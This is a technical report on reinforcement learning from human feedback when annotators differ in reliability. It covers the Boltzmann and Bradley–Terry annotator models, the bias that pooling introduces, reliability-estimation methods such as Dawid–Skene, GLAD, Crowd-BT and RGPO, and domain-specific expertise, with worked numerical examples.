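# Learning from human feedback of unequal expertise: modelling annotators and choosing whom to ask

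## Preference comparisons and the Boltzmann model of an annotator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good output, as with a summary or a reply in a conversation. They show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better. They use the answers to fit a reward model, a program that scores any output, and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two 2011 papers on learning behaviour from preferences. RLHF is now a standard step in making large language models follow instructions.

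An annotator is a person, or sometimes another source such as a medical test, that judges which of two items is better. Many papers use "labeler" or "teacher" instead. A query is one pair of items put to one annotator. The approach assumes that each item has a reward (economists would say utility), a number that measures how good the item is. The learner cannot observe the reward and has to infer it from the annotators' answers. The gap, written Δ, is the difference in reward between the two items in a query.

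### The formula

People make mistakes, so the learner needs a rule for how probable each answer is, given the rewards. It cannot treat each answer as a fact about the rewards. If one annotator prefers summary A to summary B and another prefers B to A, no set of rewards fits both answers.

The usual rule is older than computing. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each item i a positive strength π(i) and sets

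P(i over j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)).

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four.

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same rule in 1959 from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on which other options are available. Let p(i) be the probability that someone picks i from a long menu. If we remove every option except i and j, the two probabilities must keep their ratio, so the person picks i with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). This is the Bradley–Terry rule with the menu probabilities as strengths.

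Strengths must be positive, while a reward may be any number. Setting π(i) = exp(βU(i)), where U(i) is the reward of item i, takes care of that and gives the form common in AI research:

P(i over j) = exp(βU(i)) / (exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(βU(i)) leaves only the gap, Δ = U(i) − U(j):

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

This is the logistic curve. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the annotator picks the better item. At β = 0 the annotator guesses at random, and as β grows, the chance of a mistake falls toward zero. Researchers call someone who chooses by this formula Boltzmann-rational, because the formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics.

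Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, stated the model for choices of any kind: a person picks an option from a set with probability proportional to exp(β × reward of the option). A comparison is a choice between two options. Someone who demonstrates a task for a robot chooses among all the ways of doing it, and someone who switches the robot off chooses that over letting it carry on. They justified the exponential form by assuming that an agent's choices come, on average, within some margin ε of the best available reward, and as little else as possible about the agent (formally, by maximising entropy). A wider margin means a lower β.

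The log of the odds equals βΔ, and gaps add up, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Under the model, an annotator who prefers A to B at 3 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1 must prefer A to C at 9 to 1, but real annotators may not. Alternatives include the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution, though Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, concede that the Boltzmann model misses much of how people decide, but they keep it because it captures the important fact that mistakes are more likely when the two items are close in value.

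The table gives the probability that an annotator picks the better item.

| β | Gap 0.5 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 95% |
| 4 | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |

In this model, expertise reduces errors most when the difference in reward between the two options is moderate. Raising β from 1 to 4 cuts the error rate from 38% to 12% when the difference is 0.5, but only from 5% to almost zero when it is 3.

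### Only the product of β and the gap counts

The value 62% appears twice in the table, at β = 0.5 with a gap of 1 and at β = 1 with a gap of 0.5. The formula contains β and Δ only as the product βΔ, so these two cases cannot be distinguished, however many answers are collected. Doubling every reward and halving every β leaves the probability of each annotator's answers unchanged.

A value of β can therefore be interpreted only once the scale of the rewards is fixed. Two papers that both report β = 2 may describe annotators of very different skill. Without a fixed scale, the answers can still reveal the ratio between two annotators' values of β. If both judge the same pair by the same reward, and the log odds of the first are twice those of the second, then the first has twice the β. Methods for estimating β rely on this, and they recover it only up to a common factor unless the difference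 in reward between some pair of options is already known.

The zero point is also arbitrary, since adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the gaps between them. Developers choose it by convention. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues shifted the scores so that responses written by their annotators averaged zero (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

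### Fitting the reward model and training on it

Most developers fix the scale implicitly by setting β to 1 and letting the reward model learn whatever spread of scores fits the data. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each query, the fitting procedure subtracts the other item's score from the preferred item's score and applies the logistic function to the difference, which gives the probability of the annotator's actual answer. It then adjusts the model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which is maximum likelihood. If the model scores the preferred summary at 2 and the other at 1, it gives the annotator's answer a probability of 73%, for a loss (the negative log of that probability) of 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so the adjustment is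 larger.

The second stage trains the system to earn high scores. A reward model is trustworthy only near the kind of text it has learned from, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the system drifts from its starting point. Several of these papers write β for the weight of that penalty, which is unrelated to an annotator's reliability. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so it models the annotator in the same way.

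The method spread because of its results. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%.

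The fitting procedure does not depend on who gave each answer. It pools everyone's answers and fits one reward model, as if a single annotator with a single β had given them all. In the Anthropic paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that they treated all comparisons as binary and gave them equal weight, even though their interface also recorded the strength of each preference. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which learned rewards from judgements of short video clips, is an early partial exception. It assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, but used the same 10% for every annotator. Under that assumption, nobody is right more than 95% of the time, however large the difference in reward between the clips.

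The table above shows how pooling can go wrong. Suppose an annotator with β = 0.5 judges a pair with a gap of 3, and another with β = 4 judges a pair with a gap of 0.5. They pick the better item 82% and 88% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers gaps of 1.5 and 2, so it gets their order wrong. Giving everyone the same queries prevents this reversal, but the sizes of the inferred gaps are still distorted. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof by Ali Shirali and others that no single Boltzmann model can represent a mixture of different ones.

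The pooled curve has, however, passed one direct test. Bai and colleagues compared their reward model's predicted probabilities with annotators' choices on held-out data. A model for helpfulness alone followed the logistic curve closely, and one for both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. This test measures only the annotators' average behaviour, so the result would be the same if half of them were careful and half careless, provided the average was the same.

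### How often annotators disagree

To motivate their work, Freedman and colleagues write that three early language-model papers assumed a single teacher, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two options would disagree 50% of the time. The cited papers support both ends of the range, but the two figures measure different things.

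| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | annotators with researchers | 77% ± 2 | 23% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 | 27% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | annotators with each other | 72% | 28% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | annotators who supplied training data, with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 | 27% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | annotators who supplied none, with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 | 23% |
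| Bai and colleagues | annotators with researchers | about 63% | 37% |

The 37% is the least reliable of these figures. It comes from about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspected were a poor sample of their data. They had also chosen their annotators by how well they wrote, without screening them for agreement. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the comparisons at the stage when the team made its selection. The earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported even lower agreement on a harder task, picking the best of four texts, where guessing gives 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and with the annotators 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

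These numbers measure agreement, not the annotators' error rates. In the summarisation study, the researchers agreed with one another no more often than the annotators agreed with them, so the researchers' judgements can't be treated as the correct answers. Agreement also understates accuracy. If two people are each right with probability p, independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 73% agreement corresponds to each being right about 84% of the time. (If some pairs are much harder than others, average accuracy is lower than that.) Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, as the Boltzmann model predicts if the hard pairs are those with small gaps.

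The early papers give little sign that differences between annotators did any harm. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unfamiliar group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not help. These were hired teams, some of them screened and closely supervised, working on everyday text, so the result may not carry over to a pool that mixes specialists with casual crowdworkers. Still, modelling annotators individually has to improve on the crude method of treating them all alike, which already worked tolerably well.

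### Chance, ignorance and values

Two people may answer the same query differently because one of them made a chance error, the kind that β describes. For example, a tired pharmacist might compare two replies about the safe dose of a medicine, one right and the other wrong but fluent, and pick the wrong one. The pharmacist would probably pick the right one if asked again.

A layperson picks the fluent reply because they lack the knowledge to judge better. Asking them again doesn't help, but letting them check a reference book might. A low β can represent ignorance when the layperson is effectively guessing, but it fits badly when ignorance biases everyone in the same direction. Bai and colleagues did not expect their annotators to check facts, and found that they often preferred replies with broken web links. The formula cannot represent this kind of systematic error, because when β is zero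 or above it never makes the worse item the more likely choice.

Now suppose both replies give the right dose, one bluntly and the other with several sentences of reassurance. Two pharmacists may disagree about which is better without either making a mistake. Their values differ, and there is no single reward against which to measure their accuracy.

Agreement rates cannot distinguish these cases. Agreement is the same whether every annotator errs at random on one answer in six or a fixed sixth of the annotators sincerely hold the minority view on each query. The effect of a majority vote is also the same. In the summarisation study, taking the majority view of three annotators raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Putting the same query to the same person twice would help to distinguish random error from the other cases, but ordinary data collection rarely includes this,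 and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one answer per comparison. They did find that agreement between researchers rose to about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons with each other. This suggests that disagreement came more from slips and overlooked details than from deep differences of taste, at least for summaries and among colleagues who had written the criteria themselves, though politeness may also explain some of the increase.

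Most methods that model expertise assume that all annotators share one reward and differ only in β. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and leave combining different values out of scope. "Expertise" makes sense only under this assumption, since it means how reliably someone judges a given kind of query by the shared reward. If the assumption fails, a method can wrongly rate annotators as unreliable because their values differ from the others'.

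### Whom to ask, and the bandit problem

When annotators differ in β, and perhaps in price, a developer has to decide whose answers to buy. A developer who does not yet know which annotators are good can find out only by trying them. Statisticians have studied this kind of problem since the mid-twentieth century as the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A player chooses among several options, called arms, each with an unknown average payoff. The player picks one arm at a time, sees its payoff, and tries to get the largest total.

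A player has ten pulls to divide between two slot machines. Machine A is known to pay one coin with probability 0.6. Machine B is equally likely to be a good machine that pays one coin with probability 0.9 or a bad one that pays one with probability 0.1, so a first pull on it is worth 0.5 coins on average. Exploiting means pulling A ten times, for an expected 6 coins. Exploring means trying B once, which gives up an expected 0.1 coins on that pull. If B pays, it is nine times as likely to be good as bad, another pull on it is worth 0.82 coins on average, and the player keeps pulling it. If B doesn't pay, the player goes back to A. This plan earns about 6.9 coins on average.

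Exploring is more valuable when the player has more time left to use what they learn. With two pulls left, the two plans are worth almost the same, 1.21 coins against 1.20, and with one pull left the player should take A. Likewise, a developer with a budget for ten more queries has less reason to try an unknown annotator than one with a budget for ten thousand.

Papers on RLHF also use "bandit" in another sense. When Ouyang and colleagues call their training set-up a bandit environment, they mean that the system receives one prompt, gives one response and collects one reward. The arms there are the possible responses, not the annotators. Treating annotators as arms raises a difficulty that slot machines do not, because a machine's payout is visible but an annotator's answer comes with no indication of whether it is right.

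## Estimating each annotator's reliability and weighting the answers

Pooling treats a careful annotator and a careless one as a single person of middling skill, but no such person would produce their combined answers. Suppose one annotator has β = 4, the other has β = 0.2, and each gives half of the answers. The table shows how often each picks the better item, the pooled rate, and the gap a learner infers from the pooled rate with β set to 1.

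| True gap | β = 4 | β = 0.2 | Pooled | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% | 51% | 62% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 98% | 55% | 77% | 1.19 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 60% | 80% | 1.38 |

The inferred gap is the log odds of the pooled rate p, or ln(p/(1 − p)). The overall scale is arbitrary, so the change from 0.25 to 0.50 doesn't matter, but the ratios do. The largest true gap is eight times the smallest, but the largest inferred gap is less than three times the smallest. The pooled rate barely rises between the last two rows, where the curve for a single β would keep climbing. This is because the careful annotator is already right 98% of the time at a gap of 1 and has almost no room to improve, while the careless one improves only from 55% to 60%.

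The inferred gaps are also inconsistent with each other. Suppose items A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. In the pooled answers, A comes out 1.19 above B and B 1.19 above C, which implies that A is 2.37 above C, but direct comparisons of A with C give a gap of 1.38. No set of rewards can match all three gaps, so the fitted rewards are a compromise that depends on how often the annotators saw each pair.

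Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a loop of three items to prove that a single Boltzmann (Bradley–Terry) model cannot represent some of these mixtures. Under a single model, the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must have the same product as the probabilities for the loop in the other direction. For the two annotators above, the products are 0.118 and 0.044. In the paper's example, two groups assign the three items rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4, and the products are much closer, at 0.048 and 0.049. A single model can fit the pooled answers perfectly if the items come at only two levels of quality, such as code that runs and code that doesn't, because one gap then describes all the comparisons between levels. The error from pooling grows with the spread of β among the annotators and the spread of gaps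 among the queries.

Pooling the annotators' answers ranks responses correctly, given enough data, if the annotators share a reward, draw their queries from the same pool and do no worse than chance. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization (DPO) ranks responses by how often a random annotator prefers each one to a randomly drawn alternative. When everyone shares a reward, a better response scores higher on this measure with every annotator whose β is above zero. When rewards differ, a correct ranking is not guaranteed. In one of their examples, raising a third response from 2% to 4% of the sampled alternatives reverses the ranking of the other two.

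When annotators share the same reward, pooling their answers mainly distorts the sizes of the gaps in reward between responses. These sizes matter in the second stage of training, which balances reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting point. If the reward model compresses large gaps, training does too little to move the system from decent responses toward excellent ones. Pooling also wastes data, because it gives a guess as much weight as a considered judgement.

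### A likelihood with one β per annotator

The remedy keeps the formula and gives each annotator k a separate β(k). Write σ(x) for the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If annotator k prefers item w to item l, the log-likelihood of that answer is

log σ(β(k) × Δ), where Δ = U(w) − U(l),

and the fitting procedure chooses the rewards and the β values that make the sum over all answers as large as possible. It does this by following the slope. The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), and the chain rule brings out a factor of β(k), so the pull of one answer on the reward of the preferred item is

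β(k) × (1 − σ(β(k) × Δ)).

The other item gets an equal pull downwards. The bracket is the probability of the opposite answer under the current rewards, so it is larger when the answer is more surprising. β appears twice, as a multiplier and inside the bracket.

| Current gap | Answer | Pull if β = 4 | Pull if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | either | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | agrees with the current rewards | 0.07 | 0.09 |
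| 1 | contradicts the current rewards | 3.93 | 0.11 |

When the learner's reward estimates for two items are equal, the careful annotator's answer counts twenty times as much as the careless annotator's. When the estimates already differ by 1, the careful annotator's agreement barely changes them, but their disagreement changes them 36 times as much as the careless annotator's would. Multiplying each person's answers by a fixed reliability score only approximates this weighting.

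The slope for β(k) has a similar form, Δ × (1 − σ(β(k) × Δ)), summed over that annotator's answers. β rises when the annotator agrees with the current rewards more often than expected at the current β, and falls otherwise. Each answer is weighted by its gap, so a mistake on an obvious pair lowers β far more than a mistake on a close one.

Fitting the rewards this way requires the β values, which must be fitted using the rewards and a record of who gave which answer. A pooled dataset may no longer include that record.

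### Judging annotators by their agreement

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the standard solution to this circular problem for annotators who sort items into categories. Their method uses expectation–maximisation (EM). It treats the true answers as unknown and alternates between estimating them from the current estimates of each annotator's reliability and re-estimating that reliability from those answers. In the full version, each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of each answer for each possible truth, which can capture habits such as calling everything a tie. For a plain choice between two items, a single accuracy per annotator is enough.

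One round can be worked through by hand. Annotators X, Y and Z judge the same 20 pairs, all with the same gap. All three agree on 9 pairs. X is outvoted on 1 pair, Y on 5 and Z on 5.

We first take the majority vote as the truth. Annotator X matches it on 19 of 20 pairs, an accuracy of 95%, while Y and Z each match it on 15, or 75%.

The next step is to re-estimate the true answers. On the pair where X disagreed with both Y and Z, X's record gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of X's answer. Y's and Z's records each give odds of 3 to 1 against it, or 9 to 1 together. The combined odds are 19 to 9 in X's favour, so X is probably right (68%) and the majority wrong. Where Y or Z was the only one to disagree, the same calculation gives a 95% chance that the majority was right. Where all three agreed, the chance that they were right is 99.4%.

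The next step is to re-estimate each annotator's accuracy as the average probability that their answers were right. This gives 95.6% for X and 71.3% each for Y and Z. Under the Boltzmann model, the log odds of an annotator's accuracy equal β times the gap. The log odds are now 3.09 for X and 0.91 for the others, so X's β is about 3.4 times theirs, up from 2.7 times after the majority vote. In this example, further rounds push X's estimated accuracy towards 100%. Twenty answers are too few to support that estimate, so practical versions often add a prior that pulls extreme estimates back.

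Assuming equal gaps does real harm when some pairs are hard and others easy. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009). Their method, GLAD, sets the probability of a correct label to 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is the easiness of the item. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with α as the rationality parameter and β as the gap. However, GLAD gives every item its own easiness, while in a reward model the gaps have to add up across pairs.

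In one simulation, Whitehill and colleagues had 50 annotators label 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. Everyone labelled the easy images correctly, but on the hard ones good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority voting got 11.2% of the labels wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. (The paper gives the ratio of good annotators to bad as 25 to 1, but a majority vote would then almost never fail, so the ratio must be the other way round, with about two good annotators among the 50.) GLAD did better than Dawid and Skene's method because average accuracy understates how much more weight good annotators should get on the hard images. Over all the images, good annotators are right 97.5% of the time and bad ones 77%, which would give a good annotator's vote about three times the weight of a bad one's. On the hard images alone, it should have eighteen times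 the weight.

The gain was smaller with real annotators. Whitehill and colleagues asked 20 online workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine, and used two certified experts' labels as the truth. GLAD matched the experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority voting, a difference of ten photographs. Labelling every smile "not genuine" would have matched them on 64%.

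The best-known version for comparisons is Crowd-BT, by Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. It gives each annotator a number η, the probability of reporting the true preference faithfully, and sets

P(i over j) = η × σ(Δ) + (1 − η) × σ(−Δ).

At η = 0.5 the answers are noise and have no effect on the rewards. Below 0.5 the annotator tends to report the opposite of the truth, and the method reverses the answers. Under the Boltzmann model, an annotator with any β above zero makes almost no mistakes once the gap is large enough, but under this formula an annotator with η = 0.8 is never right more than 80% of the time, however obvious the pair. The formula therefore suits people who click without reading. The early study of video clips that assumed a 10% chance of a random answer used this formula with η = 0.95 for everyone.

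Chen and colleagues fit η and the item scores by joint maximum likelihood, holding one fixed while they improve the other. The result depends on the starting point because the problem has several local optima, so they suggest starting every annotator at η = 1. They also add an imaginary item that beats every real item once and loses to each once. Without it, the score of an item that never loses would grow without bound.

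They tested the method on 491 documents that already had a reading level from 1 to 12. The 624 annotators each made about 20 judgements of which of two passages was harder, for a total of 12,728. The table gives the share of document pairs that each method ordered correctly with the regularisation setting at 1.

| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair, then Bradley–Terry | 66.9% |
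| Bradley–Terry, everyone pooled | 68.2% |
| A separate noise level for each annotator | 68.6% |
| Crowd-BT | 69.8% |

The third row is closest to this report's subject, because an annotator's noise level corresponds to 1/β. The method there improved on pooling by half a percentage point. Chen and colleagues note that the annotators on this task were fairly good, which leaves less to gain, and 20 answers give little information about any one of them. Their method estimated that about half of the annotators were perfect.

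Later work keeps the same structure. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) combines the Bradley–Terry model with Dawid and Skene's treatment of workers, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds a Bayesian version whose updates need no numerical search. The baselines in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) include Crowd-BT and models that estimate a precision for each annotator, which works much like β.

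### When annotators share an error

All of these methods infer the true answer from the annotators' answers, and they assume that, given the true answer, annotators make mistakes independently. If several annotators make the same mistake, the methods treat their agreement as evidence that they are right.

Suppose five annotators judge 100 pairs of replies. In 30 of the pairs, the more fluent reply is factually wrong. Three of the annotators don't check facts and always choose the more fluent reply in those 30. The other two check facts and are right 90% of the time. On the remaining 70 pairs, each annotator is right 90% of the time, independently of the others.

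| Annotators | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| The three who don't check | 63% | 93% |
| The two who check | 90% | 66% |

An estimate that starts from majority agreement ranks the three annotators who share an error above the two careful ones. It then gives the three more weight, which makes their error look even more like the truth in the next round. More pairs of the same kind only make the wrong ranking more certain. These methods can then do worse than pooling, which leaves the two careful annotators with two of the five votes.

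Chen and colleagues simulated the extreme case, in which most annotators are wrong most of the time. They used 100 items and 100 annotators, with ten annotators judging each of 400 pairs, and varied the annotators' average quality η. The figures are again shares of pairs in the right order.

| Average η | Pooled | Crowd-BT, everyone starts at η = 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
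| 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |
| 0.17 | 14% | 12% | 88% |

At an average η of 0.33, Crowd-BT recovered the ranking almost perfectly upside down. This can happen because reversing every item's score and replacing every η by 1 − η leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. A mostly honest crowd therefore can't be distinguished from a mostly contrary one by the answers alone, and the starting point of the fit determines which ranking comes out. With β, the corresponding step is to rule out negative values, which assumes that nobody is systematically wrong. A later section covers annotators who are systematically wrong.

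### Questions with known answers

The last column of the table shows that a little outside information can be enough to break the symmetry. Each annotator answered five pairs whose true order was known, and the method used the score on those five as its first guess at η. This added about 500 answers to the original 4,000 and raised the result from 11% to 90%. Whitehill and colleagues do something similar within EM by fixing the labels of images whose true labels they know, which constrains the ability estimates for everyone who labelled those images.

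Test questions have to be hard enough to distinguish more reliable annotators from less reliable ones. On twenty test pairs with a gap of 3, an annotator with β = 1 has a 38% chance of a perfect score, and an annotator with β = 4 would almost certainly get one. With a gap of 0.5, the two would average about 12 and 18 out of 20. But developers are surest of the answer when the gap is large, so the questions they can most easily write are the least useful for telling annotators apart.

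Chen and colleagues suggest that, without an expert, the correct answer for a pair can be treated as known if more than ten annotators judged it and at least 90% agreed. This is cheap, but it selects easy pairs, and any error that nearly everyone shares is recorded as correct. In the example of the fluent replies, test questions would expose the three annotators only if some questions compared a fluent but false reply with a less fluent but accurate one, and the person who wrote them had checked the facts.

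### Recovering β from one shared pair

Freedman and colleagues, who otherwise take each annotator's β as given, prove a short theorem for estimating it. Let P be the probability that an annotator picks the worse item of a certain pair. Then

ln(1/P − 1) = β × gap.

This is the Boltzmann formula solved for the product of β and the gap. Error rates of 12% and 38% on the same pair give products of about 2.0 and 0.5, a ratio of four to one. If the gap were known to be 0.5, the β values would be about 4 and 1.

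The theorem doesn't rely on agreement between annotators, so an error they share doesn't distort the result in the same way. But applying it requires knowing which item is better, and estimating P requires many independent answers from each person to the same pair. Repeated answers aren't independent, because people remember what they said the first time. In practice a developer would have to use a batch of different pairs with equal gaps, and establishing that the gaps are equal is most of the problem the method is meant to solve.

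Freedman and colleagues tested the estimate by simulating two annotators with β values of 0.01 and 1.0. In each of 100 runs, they ran a random policy for 1,000 steps, estimated both values, and rescaled them so that the larger equalled 1. They concluded from the mean squared error of 0.061 that "this procedure is accurate".

The squared error of 0.061 is less impressive than it sounds, because its square root is about 0.25 on a scale that ends at 1. The rescaling also sets the larger estimate to exactly 1, which is its true value, so whenever the order is right, all the error is in the smaller estimate. If the 0.061 is an average over both annotators, the typical error on the smaller value is about 0.35, when the true value is 0.01. A rule that ignored the answers and always put the weaker annotator at 0.25 would have had a squared error of 0.058 on that value. The 0.061 could also come from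 six to twelve runs that got the order backwards while the rest were nearly perfect.

The difference matters to whoever uses the estimate, because an annotator with β = 0.01 picks the better item only 51% of the time at a gap of 3 and is worth nothing, while one with β = 0.25 picks it 68% of the time and might be worth paying. Some error in the estimate is unavoidable. If someone guesses n times, their estimated log odds of being right have a standard error of about 2/√n, which is 0.25 for 64 answers and 0.05 for 1,600.

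The common scale can cause trouble even when the estimates are good. In a second simulation, Freedman and colleagues treat three kinds of COVID-19 test as annotators. They use the theorem to convert published sensitivities into β values of 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a PCR test. At a reward gap of 1, these give believable accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93%. But the rewards listed for the simulation run from 0.5 for a fever to 8 for no symptoms. At a gap of 7.5, the antigen test would make about one mistake in 20,000 comparisons. Unless the code rescales the rewards, the simulated tests were far more accurate than real ones.

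### Training language models with annotator reliability

Most of the methods so far produce a ranking or a set of labels. Two recent papers apply the idea to training language models, and both build on DPO.

Shirali and colleagues avoid estimating β by keeping only the pairs on which annotators agree. Suppose annotators with β = 4 and β = 0.2 both judge every pair. On the pairs where they agree, their odds multiply, exp(4Δ) × exp(0.2Δ) = exp(4.2Δ), so the answers follow a single Boltzmann curve with β = 4.2 and the learner recovers the gaps in the right proportions. However, at a gap of 0.25 these two disagree 49% of the time, so the learner discards about half of its close pairs. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types of annotator, no loss of this direct kind can use the contested pairs and still give the right answer. The alternative is to train a separate reward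 model for each type, which takes more computation and storage. They derived these results for groups whose rewards differ, where the method recovers the average reward. Annotators who share a reward and differ only in β are a special case.

Their exact method needs an answer from every type of annotator on every pair. They offer an approximate correction to DPO for cases where the learner knows only which answers came from the same person. They also prove that no method can reliably rank responses by average reward when answers are fully anonymous and annotators' rewards differ.

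Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability explicitly. Their method, reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), first runs Dawid and Skene's procedure on the annotators' votes, where the possible answers are the first response, the second response, or a tie. It drops every pair whose most probable true answer is a tie. Each annotator's reliability score is their probability of giving the right answer, averaged over the three categories. RGPO then weights the votes on each remaining pair by these scores and multiplies the pair's DPO loss by a number that is larger when the weighted vote is more one-sided.

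The pair weights and reliability scores both vary only modestly. At the setting in their main comparison, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators has 0.51, so the contested pair still has more than half the influence of the unanimous one. In one of the two datasets, reliability scores run from 0.48 to 0.70, so the best annotator's vote counts about 1.5 times as much as the worst's. The factors in the likelihood above were 20 and 36, but those annotators differ much more.

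Huang and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on two datasets, using DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. The baselines used the same training methods on labels that gave every annotator an equal vote. RGPO beat the baselines in 32 of 36 comparisons on automatic benchmarks, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. Ten of the 15 involved SimPO, which was unstable on one of the datasets. On that dataset, plain SimPO lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% to 12.3%, while SimPO with RGPO lowered it to 25.6%.

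Their ablation removed parts of the method in turn, using DPO on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. The figures are win rates against versions of GPT-4.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident pairs | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimation | 35.8% | 42.5% |
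| RGPO without loss weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The estimation step accounts for most of the gain. It also raises the share of pairs that count as ties, and are therefore dropped, from 12% to 29%. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from dropping contested pairs, as the argument about unanimous pairs suggests. Dropping pairs on which the annotators felt unsure recovered about half of the gain on Arena-Hard and a fifth of it on AlpacaEval 2. A run that dropped as many pairs by raw disagreement alone would separate the effect of dropping contested pairs from that of the estimation itself, but the ablation doesn't include one.

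The results on HelpSteer2, the other dataset, suggest the same thing. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each answer's position in the list as a stand-in, as if one person had given all the first answers, another all the second answers, and so on for six people. They found systematic differences between the positions and argue that these carry useful information. But the gains with DPO were about as large as on MultiPref even though nobody knew who had given which answer, so it is hard to attribute those gains to knowledge of individual people.

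MultiPref records its annotators, and their scores average 0.65, with most between 0.5 and 0.8. Some fall below 0.4, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs. A low score may therefore mean only that the person has labelled too little to be judged. They also write that the scores account for the difficulty of the pairs, but a confusion matrix has no term for difficulty, and GLAD's simulation shows that leaving it out can make the results worse. The matrix has no term for subject either. RGPO gives each person one score across all subjects, although MultiPref mixes ordinary annotators with domain experts, whose advantage presumably lies mostly in their own domains.

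## Expertise that changes with the question

A single β describes someone who is equally reliable on every subject. Suppose a pharmacist judges medical replies with β = 4 and code with β = 0.2, and a programmer does the reverse. At a gap of 0.5, each picks the better item 88% of the time in their own field and 52% of the time outside it. If half the questions are medical and half are about code, both are right 70% of the time overall, and a method with one number per annotator gives both a β of about 1.7. This gives no basis for sending the medical questions to the pharmacist. When the two disagree about a medical reply, the method counts their answers equally, although the pharmacist is right in 87% of such cases. Collecting more answers does not fix this, because it only makes the estimate of 1.7 more precise.

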